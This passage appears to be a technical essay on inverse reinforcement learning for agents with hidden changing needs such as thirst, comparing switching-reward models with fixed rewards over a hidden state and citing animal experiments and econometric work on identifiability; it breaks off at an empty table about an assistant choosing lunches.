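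SWIRL was also tested on simulated trips through a small grid, where the true rewards were known. Only the version with both additions recovered them accurately. Because the simulated agent did switch between a water reward and a home reward, the test shows that SWIRL can recover switching rewards when they exist, but not what it would infer about an agent with one reward and changing thirst.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, removed the fixed limit on memory. Their method, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything it has read so far. At each step the network reads the mouse's place and action and gives every mode a weight. If f_k is the weight on mode k, and π_k(a | s) is the probability that a mouse in that mode would make the move it made, then the probability that the mouse was in mode k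 is

f_k × π_k(a | s) / [f₁ × π₁(a | s) + f₂ × π₂(a | s) + …]

The learner alternates between updating the network and refitting each mode's reward, much as before. The network does not receive thirst as an input, but it could in principle track how long ago or how often the mouse drank.

### A frustration counter

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose hidden variable they had written themselves. The agent starts out moving toward a goal in one corner of a five-by-five grid. Each time it meets a barrier, a frustration counter goes up by one. The agent's chance of switching goals is 0.15 times the counter, up to a maximum of 0.9, so it is 15% after one barrier and 45% after three. When the agent switches, it heads back to where it started and the counter resets to zero. The learner receives the agent's moves but not the counter.

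In an example from the paper, PRISM's estimate of the agent's mode followed the counter and changed sharply after several barriers. PRISM also predicted moves slightly better than hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which gives the agent no way to accumulate frustration. The comparison of recovered rewards was less decisive. For this comparison, Sheng and colleagues measured the error in the grid-square values that each learned reward produced.

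| Method | Error for the "goal" reward | Error for the "abandon" reward |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| The same approach with one reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The paper says that PRISM had the smallest error for both rewards, but by its own figures the single reward had a smaller error on the first. The single reward had the largest error on the second, as expected when one reward has to serve two purposes and mostly fits one.

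The simulation shows that a network can track a hidden quantity that builds up from visible events. This is useful for modeling fatigue or thirst, but it isn't evidence of what such a quantity does in a mouse. Sheng and colleagues programmed the counter to select one of two behaviors. If they had instead kept one fixed reward and made each barrier slightly lower the goal's value, the network might have tracked that counter just as well.

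### What the scores mean

These studies score a model by its held-out log-likelihood. They fit the model to most of the sequences, then average the logarithm of the probability it gave to each move the mouse made in the rest. A model that gave every one of those moves a probability of 1 would score zero. In the labyrinth, where the model allows four moves, random guessing scores log(1/4), or −1.39.

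PRISM with three modes scored −0.65, SWIRL with a two-place memory scored −0.73, and PRISM with a single mode, which amounts to one reward over location, scored −0.87. If these scores are natural logarithms, the models gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, 48% and 42%, respectively. So letting the reward vary clearly helps, and the differences among the ways of varying it are smaller.

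The gap between PRISM and SWIRL is less certain than it looks. Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM with the version of SWIRL that has a two-place memory, although Ke and colleagues had already found that versions with longer memories predict better. PRISM's network also reads the mouse's action before setting the mode weights for that step, so it could use what the mouse did to choose weights that explain that action.

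For example, suppose one mode turns left 90% of the time, another turns right 90% of the time, and a mouse turns left or right at random. A forecaster who doesn't know the next turn can do no better than 50%, a score of log(0.5), or −0.69. A network that has already received the turn as input can put all its weight on the matching mode and score log(0.9), or −0.11, without predicting anything. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues penalized rapid changes of mode, which should limit this effect. But unless their test score infers the mode without using the current action, the −0.65 partly reflects knowledge of the action being predicted. Ke and colleagues score each move with mode probabilities that depend only on earlier steps.

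The scores also don't show how many goals a mouse has. PRISM's score kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added modes, to −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. They chose three partly because the gains were slowing and partly because three modes matched activities they could name. A mouse with one reward and many levels of thirst could produce the same improvement, since each new mode could represent a narrower range of thirst.

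PRISM also finds modes that a change of needs is unlikely to explain. Sheng and colleagues applied it to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, and it divided the movements into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. They take this as a sign that artificial agents switch goals too. But someone who uses a robot arm to put a pan on a stove may have the same goal throughout, while the best movement depends on whether the gripper is holding the pan. PRISM received the scene only as one of 2,048 coarse categories of image, which may not have recorded that difference reliably. If so, the modes made up for information missing from the state, as they did for the goat.

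### The comparison that is missing

None of the four papers that introduced these methods tests one reward over both location and thirst. Ashwood and colleagues compared their method with fixed rewards over location. The single-reward model that Ke and colleagues used takes only the current location and action as input, so it includes neither memory nor thirst. The single-reward models that the other two papers apply to the labyrinth also leave out thirst. All of these models correspond to the first column of the goat's table, so the papers offer no example for the last column.

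A different experiment in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* comes closest to the missing test. Nine water-restricted mice chose between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water, and the correct side changed once a mouse was choosing it reliably. Here the state included the mouse's last three choices and their results. Models with several modes predicted the choices much better than a model with one reward over the same history.

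This test is fairer than the ones in the labyrinth, because the single reward also took past trials into account. But it covered only the last three, in sessions that averaged about 87 trials. A mouse's thirst depends on all the water it has drunk since the session began, which is hard to estimate from three trials. In one mode the researchers found, "disengaged", mice chose at random after an error. A mouse that had nearly drunk its fill might well behave like that. Every correct choice gave water, so the researchers could have added the number of correct choices so far as a rough measure of satiation.

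A similar model for the labyrinth would not be hard to write down. Thirst could rise by a small amount a at every second and fall by b with each drink, and the reward could be

r(s, thirst) = thirst × water(s) + other(s)

where water(s) is high at the port and other(s) covers home and the rest of the maze. The records show when a mouse visited the port, so a learner could calculate both its thirst and the time since its last successful visit. It would need the whole seven hours for this. A sequence of 500 steps cut from the middle doesn't show how thirsty the mouse was at the start.

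The size of the problem doesn't justify leaving out thirst and the port's timer. With ten levels of thirst and ten readings of the timer, 127 places make 12,700 combinations, fewer than the 16,129 that Sheng and colleagues count for SWIRL's two-place memory. The extra rule for thirst would add only a few parameters, whereas PRISM's network has about 50,000.

If this model predicted the held-out moves as well as PRISM does, the hidden modes would be unnecessary for prediction. If it did worse, its rule for thirst might be wrong, or mice might persist with a goal after their needs have changed, as the mice with two spouts did in Richman and colleagues' experiment. Both models should include the timer. Otherwise the new model might predict better only because it had information about when the port was ready.

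### Plans that treat every goal as permanent

The four methods share a further assumption, which matters for any animal that looks ahead. To work out how a mouse in mode k would behave, the learner calculates the long-run value of each action in that mode. In PRISM and hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the equation is

Q_k(s, a) = r_k(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q_k(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next places s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Because the same k appears on both sides, a mouse in the water mode plans as though it will always want water, even though another part of the model predicts that the mode will soon change. SWIRL also makes a separate plan for each mode. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning makes a separate plan for each second, as if that second's reward will never change.

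The assumption makes the calculation much easier. Sheng and colleagues prove that their learning problem splits exactly into a separate problem for each reward. It could not split this way if the plan for one mode depended on the rewards of the others.

But it can make planning ahead look like goal switching. Suppose a mouse is five steps from home, where it will get a reward of 10, and visiting the water port on the way would add two steps. With γ = 0.95, the value that Ke and colleagues use, the detour lowers the discounted reward for getting home from 7.74 to 6.98. Water is worth nothing in the home mode, so the model predicts that the mouse will go straight home. Now suppose the mouse will be thirsty in 20 steps, and drinking on the way would reduce its discomfort at that point by 4 units. The discounted value of that reduction is 1.43, which is more than the 0.76 lost by the detour.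 A mouse that plans ahead therefore stops to drink, and the learner has to represent the stop as a switch to the water mode and back.

This matters in practice because the discount factors are high. In the study of hierarchical inverse Q-learning, trips were only about 20 steps long, and the researchers set γ to 0.99. A reward 20 steps away therefore keeps 82% of its value, so each mode's plan gives substantial weight to rewards beyond the end of the trip, even though the mouse has usually changed mode by then.

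One could repair the equation by averaging over the modes that may come next. If Λ_kj is the chance of moving from mode k to mode j, the new version is

Q_k(s, a) = r_k(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × Λ_kj × max Q_j(s′, a′)

with the sum now running over next modes as well as next places. A mouse in the home mode would then give some value to being near the port, because it might soon want water. The drink on the way home would no longer require a switch, but the learner would have to fit all the rewards together.

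## Can an observer tell a fixed reward over a hidden state from a reward that switches?

Not without further assumptions. The mouse in the labyrinth seemed to have a water reward at one moment and a home reward at the next. Call these r₁ and r₂, let z be the hidden mode, and add z to the state:

R(s, z, a) = r_z(s, a)

This R is a single fixed function. When the mode switches from water to home, the port becomes less rewarding because the state has changed, just as food is less rewarding after a meal. The rule for switching between modes becomes part of the rule for how the state changes.

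A fixed reward over a hidden state can also be rewritten as a reward that switches. The goat in the pen had whole-number hunger and thirst levels from 0 to 6, which makes 49 combinations. If we treat each combination as a mode with its own rewards for bites and sips, we get a switching-reward model with 49 reward functions that acts exactly like the original goat. For example, a bite takes the goat from mode (6, 5) to mode (4, 5).

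Each translation between the two descriptions keeps the same rewards, the same rule for how the hidden variable changes, and the same planning horizon. Both descriptions therefore give every possible record the same probability, and no experiment can tell them apart. Even an agent that acts as though its present mode will last forever fits the fixed-reward description, if we assume it falsely believes that its thirst never changes.

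The same behavior can seem to fit either description. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, a learner may conclude that B is better and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. A learner with hidden modes would instead find two reward functions. Benac and colleagues keep one reward and look for the smallest amount of missing information that would make the doctors' choices look nearly optimal. In their formula, however, the missing information enters as an adjustment to the reward in each recorded episode, so one could just as well say that every episode has a slightly different reward function.

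### Assumptions that make the question meaningful

People who explain behavior by a need such as thirst usually assume more than a hidden variable:

- The variable responds to what the agent consumes.
- The agent plans for future changes in the variable.
- One simple law links the rewards at different levels. A bite is worth 4 × hunger − 4 to the goat at every level of hunger. Without such a law, the 49 modes need 98 separate numbers for bites and sips.

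People who speak of a switching reward usually assume that the mode changes on its own, that the agent serves only the current mode, and that the rewards need not resemble one another. But some of these assumptions can hold without the others. For example, a meal might trigger a change of mode in an animal that never looks ahead. An observer will learn more by testing each assumption separately than by asking which label is right.

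A general preference for simplicity doesn't settle whether a reward is fixed or switches. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that change over time. Infinitely many sequences of rewards fit the same behavior, even if the observer knows the exact probability of every action at every moment. They propose choosing the sequence with the fewest switches, and give an algorithm that finds it by working backward and extending each stretch of constant reward as far as possible.

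That rule is sensible, but the number of switches depends on what the observer includes in the state. An observer who records only the place and actions of the goat that had to cross the pen needs two switches, from a food reward to a water reward and then to a reward for resting. Adding hunger and thirst to the state removes the need for both switches.

### The planning test

Suppose an agent's drive is its thirst squared, and its reward in each period is minus its drive, with discount factor γ = 0.9. It isn't thirsty now, but next period it will be 5 units short of water and have nothing to drink. Any water it drinks now will reduce that shortage but give it a surplus until then.

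| Drunk now | Cost now | Thirst next period | Cost next period | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 + 8.1 = 12.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

An agent that plans for its thirst drinks before it is thirsty. As with shivering before the cold, the best response is partial. The agent drinks about 2.4 units, for a total penalty of 11.8. An agent that follows only its current mode doesn't drink, because the penalty is 4 for drinking and 0 for not drinking.

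Drinking before thirst arrives is evidence of planning, but not of a fixed reward, since an agent that foresaw a switch to a water reward might do the same. The agent may also have learned to drink at a certain signal without foreseeing anything. The experimenter can check for this by varying the coming thirst and when water will be available. A planner should drink about 4.7 units if the coming thirst is 10, but nothing yet if water will be available as soon as the thirst arrives. An animal that drinks the same amount each time is probably acting from habit.

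A refusal to drink is harder to interpret. If the only drink on offer is 2 units, taking it lowers the total penalty only when 4 + 9γ < 25γ, which requires γ > 0.25. An agent with a fixed reward would refuse the drink if it was very impatient, with γ below 0.25, or if it didn't know what was coming.

The observer's method can also make the test unreliable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that many methods tacitly assume a shortsighted agent, because they make the probability of an action depend only on its immediate reward. If the agent drank 2 units without being thirsty, such a method would have to infer that drinking is rewarding enough in itself to offset 4 units of discomfort.

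### Meals, delays and distance

Other tests change what has already happened to the agent, or where it is. With these tests, an experimenter can distinguish the goat that has to cross the pen from a clockwork goat, which has a food reward for two steps and then a water reward for two steps, whatever it has eaten. The clockwork goat's water reward is large enough to justify any of the trips below. Both goats eat twice, cross the pen and drink twice, so an observer who only watches can't tell them apart.

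| What the experimenter does | Goat with hunger and thirst | Clockwork goat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds it 2 units of hay beforehand | one bite, then crosses | two bites, then crosses |
| Feeds it 4 units of hay beforehand | crosses at once | two bites, then crosses |
| Holds it still for the first two steps | two bites, then crosses | crosses at once |
| Moves the trough, so that crossing costs 14 instead of 6 | three bites, then crosses | two bites, then crosses |

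If feeding the goat beforehand shortens its next meal, the hidden variable responds to intake, as it seems to in mice, whose choices shift when researchers withhold food or water. Testing earlier meals of 2 and 4 units gives more information, because both would have the same effect if eating merely triggered a change of mode, but the larger one would have a larger effect if eating reduced hunger.

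An observer can also change the size of each bite, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose each bite lowers hunger by 1 instead of 2. The first bite is now worth 36 − 25 = 11, which is still more than the 10 a sip is worth after the penalty for crossing. The next is worth 25 − 16 = 9, so the goat leaves after eating a quarter as much as it did with full-sized bites. An observer who expected a hungry goat to make up the difference with extra bites would wrongly rule out hunger.

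The delay separates switches that follow intake from switches that follow elapsed time. A short delay works best because real needs also grow with time, so a long one would change the goat's hunger as well as the time elapsed. The result may partly support both explanations, since the choices of the mice with two spouts depended on both their needs and the length of the wait.

Moving the trough tests whether one law links the rewards. A longer stay at the hay proves little by itself, but the same formula predicts exactly three bites with no new numbers, which is stronger evidence. A modeler could give the clockwork goat a longer food mode whenever the trough is farther away, but would have to choose a new length for each distance or find a law that sets it.

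### When the past is only a clue

Economists met a similar problem in employment records, where people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Under state dependence, being out of work itself makes later unemployment more likely, for instance because people lose skills. Under heterogeneity, people differ in unmeasured ways that affect their chance of unemployment, and their past is only evidence of those differences.

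Heckman used urns to illustrate how past events can help predict later ones with or without affecting them. Each person draws a ball from an urn and puts it back, and a red ball stands for the event, such as a spell of work. If new red balls go into a person's urn every time they draw red, the draw changes their later chances, which is state dependence. If instead someone swaps a random part of the contents for balls from a larger urn after every draw, whatever its color, earlier draws have no effect on later ones. They still help predict later draws because some of the same balls remain.

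Eating reduces hunger, which makes an animal less likely to choose food afterward. A mode that switches on its own changes regardless of what the animal does. An observer could tell the two apart by feeding the animal beforehand and seeing whether this changes its later choices.

Combining records from different individuals can also mislead an observer. Suppose half the mice in a study choose water 90% of the time and half choose it 10% of the time, and no mouse's choice depends on its previous one. In the combined data, a choice of water follows another choice of water 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, which an observer could mistake for mice persisting in a goal. The differences between mice could also hide satiation, because they would obscure a small drop in each mouse's interest in water after a drink.

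Heckman's remedy was to follow each person over time and allow each a separate baseline. In his data on married women, estimates that accounted poorly for differences between the women greatly exaggerated the effect of past work on later employment, although a real effect remained for women past their childbearing years. But a separate baseline removes only lasting differences, and Heckman found that the unmeasured influences on employment also drifted over time, as a hidden mode would. His fuller model allows for both this drift and state dependence.

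### What an observer could learn if thirst were visible

A mouse is either thirsty or not, and the observer can see which. It drinks 80% of the time when it is thirsty and 20% of the time when it isn't. After drinking, it is not thirsty at the next step, and after waiting, it is. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, both of the rewards below produce exactly this behavior in the usual model of partly random choice.

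| Situation | Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | drink | 1.39 | 0 |
| Thirsty | wait | 0 | 0 |
| Not thirsty | drink | 0 | 0.15 |
| Not thirsty | wait | 1.39 | 2.93 |

The thirsty mouse enjoys the drink under reward A, but under reward B it drinks only because it will be comfortable afterward.

Cao and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general. Choose any value v(s) for being in each state, and the reward

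R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

makes the observed policy π optimal in this model. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one free number for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with essentially the same result in 2002.

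A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the experimenter swaps the water for a liquid that tastes the same but doesn't quench thirst, and the mouse learns this. The thirsty mouse still drinks 80% of the time under reward A, but only 50% of the time under reward B, because drinking has become pointless. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors in a suitable environment, determines the reward up to an added constant, as long as the reward stays the same.

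*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an observer who can choose the agent's environments. The agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state. If the observer can choose any consequences for the agent's actions, a small number of experiments determines the reward up to its scale and a constant added to every state's reward. No such experiment can determine those two quantities.

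However, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of environments is enough to determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, suppose the mouse's water mode starts and stops on its own. Adding 100 to every reward the mouse gets in that mode wouldn't change its behavior, because it can neither bring the mode about nor prevent it.

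Thirst is different because the mouse can control it. If being thirsty earned a bonus of 100, the mouse would stop drinking. Behavior can therefore show whether an agent is better off with or without a need, but not which mode it is better off in when the modes switch on their own. An observer who only wants to predict behavior doesn't need to know which mode is better. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which an observer can predict the best behavior in a new environment without knowing the exact reward.

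### When the observer's model is wrong

An observer with only one environment and one theory of the agent can conclude less. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for the standard models of behavior, a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to produce the right behavior in another, however small the difference between the environments. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

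They also showed that the standard models can't tolerate an error in the discount factor or in the rule for how the state changes, though the usual models of partly random choice can tolerate an error about how random the agent is. So misjudging how carefully a thirsty mouse chooses is less serious than wrongly assuming that its thirst will stay the same.

These worst-case results mean that some rewards that fit the behavior will fail in the new environment, not that a given learner will pick one of them. A law such as the squared drive excludes most of the alternatives, which helps if the law is right, but it may also exclude the true reward if the law is wrong.

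### What an observer could learn when thirst is hidden

The results of Cao and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate assume that the observer sees the whole state. Hu and Shum drop this assumption in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* (working paper 2008, revised version published 2012). They consider records of many agents, each with a hidden variable that persists, affects the agent's choices and may respond to its past choices. Under certain conditions, five consecutive periods of data are enough to determine how choices depend on the hidden variable and how the variable changes, or four if these rules stay the same over time. So an observer could in principle discover, without feeding anyone beforehand, that drinking lowers a hidden variable.

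The proof's conditions are demanding, though. The present state must contain everything from the past that matters for what comes next, and the records must be detailed enough to reflect small differences in the hidden variable. If thirst varies continuously but the records contain only "eat", "drink" or "stop", the proof doesn't apply. A continuous measurement that thirst affects, such as the amount drunk each time, might be enough.

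Hu and Shum illustrate the problem with a bus depot manager who decides each week whether to replace an engine. The observer sees the engine's mileage but not a hidden variable such as road conditions. Their conditions fail if the hidden variable affects only the cost of keeping the old engine, but should hold if it affects how fast the mileage rises. Similarly, a mouse's hidden thirst is harder to recover if it affects only which spout the mouse chooses than if it also affects how much the mouse drinks.

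Finding the rewards then takes further assumptions. Hu and Shum take the discount factor as known and set the reward for one action to zero in every state. For a thirsty animal, that action might be doing nothing. But if thirst is unpleasant in itself, doing nothing is worse for a thirsty animal than for one that has just drunk, so the assumption rules out a difference that a theory of needs is supposed to explain.

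### What stays undetermined

Behavior doesn't reveal the units of a hidden variable. Doubling every thirst reading and dividing the squared result by four gives the same drive. Benac and colleagues meet this problem when they try to measure how much information is missing. In a linear reward, a larger weight can make the hidden factor as small as they like, so they restrict how the factor can enter the reward before measuring its size. The zero point is arbitrary too, since a water level of 40 with a set point of 45 produces the same deficit as a level of 95 with a set point of 100.

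Even the shape of the law depends on how the observer labels the levels. Hu and Shum note that an observer can't distinguish an unobserved variable from a relabeled version that keeps its levels in the same order. If u is the goat's squared thirst, its drive from thirst equals u, but a sip lowers u by 16 when u is 25 and by 8 when u is 9. The diminishing returns now come from how the body responds to a sip rather than from the reward. To tell whether the body or the reward has diminishing returns, an observer has to tie thirst to something measurable, such as grams of water.

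An observer who knows the law may still be uncertain about the starting level. With the trough beside the hay, a goat that began with hunger 5.5 and thirst 4 would have acted exactly like the original, which began with 6 and 5. The uncertainty is far greater if the record ends after four actions, because a goat that began with hunger 60 and thirst 59 would also have alternated between bites and sips. To tell these two goats apart, the observer would have to watch until one of the goats stopped.

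## How can a learner estimate a hidden need and act on it?

A goat that alternates between hay and water may be 6 units short of food or 60, and its actions don't reveal which until it stops. In the meantime, a learner can give each possible level of need a probability and revise the probabilities after every action. Joint estimation does this while also fitting the reward. The learner chooses three rules in advance, each of which may contain unknown numbers:

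- Dynamics, p(h′ | h, a): how the hidden need h changes after action a.
- Reward, R(h, a): how the value of an action depends on the need.
- Choice rule, π(a | h): how likely the agent is to take each action, given those values.

Together, the rules give a probability that the need followed a particular path h₁, h₂, … and that the agent took the recorded actions a₁, a₂, … along the way. Adding up these probabilities over every possible path gives the likelihood of the record:

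Σ p(h₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × p(h₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

The learner then looks for the unknown numbers that make the likelihood as high as possible.

### One sip and a departure

An animal comes to a bowl of water. Its thirst is 1, 3 or 5, and the learner considers these equally likely. The drive is thirst squared, and a sip removes 2 units of thirst. The log-odds of drinking rather than leaving are a quarter of the sip's reward, so the animal takes a sip worth 8 with log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88. The animal takes one sip and leaves.

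| Thirst on arrival | Chance of a sip | Thirst after the sip | Chance of then leaving | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The learner gets the revised probabilities by dividing each product by the sum of all three, which is almost exactly 1. After the sip alone, the probabilities were 0.21, 0.37 and 0.42, so a thirst of 5 looked most likely. The departure makes that level the least likely, because a very thirsty animal would probably have kept drinking.

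Knowing when the animal last drank would help the learner tell a thirst level of 1 from a level of 3. Suppose thirst was at 1 after that drink and has since had a one-in-four chance each hour of rising by 2, up to a maximum of 5.

| Time since the last drink | Thirst 1 | Thirst 3 | Thirst 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 1 hour | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

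After 16 hours, the prior probability of a thirst of 5 is so high that one early departure doesn't outweigh it. *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?* (2026), a study of income risk, also uses the actual time between two observations to calculate how a hidden state is likely to have changed, so the observations need not be evenly spaced.

If thirst can change randomly between actions, the number of possible paths grows quickly, reaching about 3.5 billion with three levels and 20 actions. The learner can avoid listing them by keeping one probability for each level and updating all three after every action.

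The example took the choice rule as given, but a learner would usually have to estimate how strongly thirst affects choice. One visit isn't enough, because the likelihood of a sip and a departure is 33.3% whether the log-odds are a quarter of the reward or the whole reward. The learner needs many visits, and it must fix the units of thirst by convention, since behavior doesn't reveal them.

The animal at the bowl is also shortsighted. If it planned ahead, the learner would have to solve the animal's planning problem again for each set of parameter values it tests. In *Model-Adaptive Approach to Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Large State Spaces* (2025), 10,000 such trials take between 1.6 and 3.3 days, even with a faster method for solving a model of household shopping.

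The animal may also misunderstand its own situation. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) uses foraging behavior to jointly estimate the reward, the rules the animal assumes its world follows, and its changing beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends this to continuous movement. It first trains artificial agents to act well under a range of assumptions, then searches for the assumptions that best match the observed behavior. The method recovered a simulated agent's true assumptions. In both papers the hidden variable is a belief, not a need, but a learner could use the same approach for an animal that underestimates how thirsty it will become.

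Economists have similar models for people whose choices depend on a hidden, persistent state. In *Hidden Rust Models*, Connault (2014) proved that if the data determine a discrete model's unknown parameters at one setting, they do so at almost every setting. A researcher can therefore check, before collecting any data, whether the data could determine the parameters of a proposed model of thirst.

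### Worms with a known feeding history

An experimenter who controls the need has less to infer. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) kept *C. elegans* roundworms at 20°C, some with plenty of food and some with none. They then put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that had no food and was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour.

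A worm can't know its position on the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature and how fast the temperature was changing. They also allowed for the worm's tendency to keep moving in the same direction:

π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) × e^v(s′)

Here p(s′ | s) is the chance that the worm would drift from s to s′ without steering, and v(s′) is the long-run value of being in s′. If two states are equally likely under drift but the value of one is higher by 1, the worm is about 2.7 times as likely to enter the higher-valued state. The researchers assumed that similar states have similar values, found the values that best fit the tracks, and calculated the rewards from those values.

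The fed and starved worms were fitted separately. For fed worms, the best state was a steady 20°C. Warming was good below that temperature and cooling was good above it. For starved worms, 20°C was worse than the temperatures around it, and the rate of temperature change did not guide them. A learner that combined the two groups would have mixed an attraction to 20°C with an avoidance of it.

The experiment doesn't show that hunger caused the difference, because the starved worms could also have learned that there was no food at 20°C. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the fed worms' directed movement comes from a learned link between temperature and food. To separate hunger from learning, an experimenter could raise all the worms with food at 20°C and then starve half of them at another temperature.

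Two separate fits also don't predict what a half-starved worm would do. Predicting that would require a rule linking value to hunger, and testing the rule would require more than two levels of feeding. Even the fed worms went without food for the hour of the test, but the model treated their values as constant.

Carroll and colleagues outline a similar procedure for people. A learner would group people by state of mind, infer one reward function for each group, and use records of individuals to learn how people move between states. They assume that the learner can observe these states and that people in the same state share the same rewards. An assistant could ask people whether they are hungry, but moods and values would be harder to sort into groups.

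Researchers can also record a signal from inside the animal. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes 159 recordings of mice exploring an arena while their dopamine was measured. The method infers a range of possible rewards for each change of behavior, such as from sniffing to grooming, and compares it with the range of dopamine levels. The paper concludes that behavior alone reveals some of the variability in dopamine release. However, dopamine also responds to surprise, so it doesn't measure need directly. A blood test for dehydration would better help a learner estimate thirst.

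### What is in the cupboard?

A household might use one bottle of laundry detergent a week and buy four whenever there is a sale, which is every fourth week. The stock in the cupboard reduces its wish to buy, much as a full stomach reduces the wish to eat. An analyst who saw only purchases and prices would miss this. They would find four bottles sold at the low price and none at the normal price, and would conclude that the household is extremely sensitive to price, even though a permanent price cut wouldn't make it wash more clothes.

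Store records don't include the stock, but an economist can reconstruct it:

stock next week = stock this week + amount bought − amount used

Hendel and Nevo (2006), in *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior*, used two years of scanner data to estimate a model of households that plan ahead in this way. They found that models that ignore this planning overestimate by 30% how strongly a product's sales respond to its own price.

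The scanner records neither the initial stock nor the amount used each week, so the model has to supply both. The effect of a wrong initial stock depends on how the household uses its supplies. If it uses a quarter of its stock every week, an initial error of 10 units shrinks to 1 after eight weeks. If it uses a fixed amount, the error doesn't shrink until the cupboard is empty. A learner that reconstructs hunger from a list of meals has the same difficulty, and it also has to account for snacks that aren't on the list.

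If households plan ahead, a learner must also estimate how much they care about the future. Researchers couldn't estimate this with earlier stockpiling models, so they had to assume a discount factor. Ching and Osborne (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Forward-looking Behavior*, solved the problem by noting that storage cost depends on the number of packages, not on how much is in them. A nearly full bottle and a nearly empty one take up the same space, but the household with the nearly empty bottle will run out sooner. If that household is more likely to buy another, researchers can use the difference to estimate how much it cares about running out.

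The weekly discount factor averaged 0.71 and varied widely between people. At that rate, a benefit four weeks away counts for about a quarter as much as one now. Ching and Osborne calculated that a model with the usual assumed value would overpredict the extra sales from deeper price discounts by 18% in the short term and 15% in the long term. A similar method might work for an animal's needs if an experimenter could find something that changes its future thirst without changing how it feels now.

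### Learning what to remember

A learner may not know which past events affect the agent's reward. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, try to infer this from behavior. They represent the reward as a reward machine, which has a few memory states and switches between them when the agent reaches certain places. The reward depends on both the place and the memory state. In one task, the agent has to take coffee to an office without bumping into the decorations. The office gives no reward until the agent has picked up coffee, so the agent seems to switch goals from the coffee machine to the office, even though its reward function stays the same.

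The learner sees where the agent goes, but not its rewards or memory states. It starts with a random machine and uses the agent's route to work out which memory state the agent would have been in at each step. It then calculates how likely an agent planning for that machine's rewards would be to take the recorded actions. It then changes part of the machine at random and repeats the calculation. It keeps changes that improve the fit. It also sometimes accepts a change that makes the fit worse, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck. It favors machines with few rewards and few changes of memory.

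Topper and colleagues tested the method in three small grids. The learner inferred a machine, then planned its behavior to maximize the inferred reward. The table shows the true rewards that the learner and the demonstrator earned.

| Task | Memory states | Demonstrator's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, drying off first if wet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Take coffee to the office | 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
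| Choose between weak and strong coffee | 4 | 1.37 | 2.00 |

The learner could outperform the demonstrator because the demonstrator made random errors. In the last task, weak coffee was worth 1 and strong coffee 2, so the learner brought strong coffee every time. The test used the same grids as the demonstrations, so it doesn't show that the inferred machines would work elsewhere.

Topper and colleagues also told the learner how many memory states to use and which reward values were possible. That would be a serious limitation for hunger and thirst. The goat's 49 combinations of hunger and thirst would need 49 memory states, which could be connected in more than 10²⁴⁸ ways even with three kinds of place. A rule such as "each bite lowers hunger by 2" rules out nearly all of those connection patterns. Reward machines are better suited to needs with a few distinct levels, such as having coffee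 or not.

### Serving a need that keeps changing

Suppose an assistant starts choosing the man's lunch on the third day, after he has chosen the noodle soup (A) and then the curry (B). When he hasn't eaten either for a while, A is worth 10 to him and B is worth 8, and each is worth less for a few days after he eats it. The assistant could serve the lunch he chose last, the one with the higher average value, or the one worth more to him that day.

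| What the assistant serves | Days 3 to 6 | Daily value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
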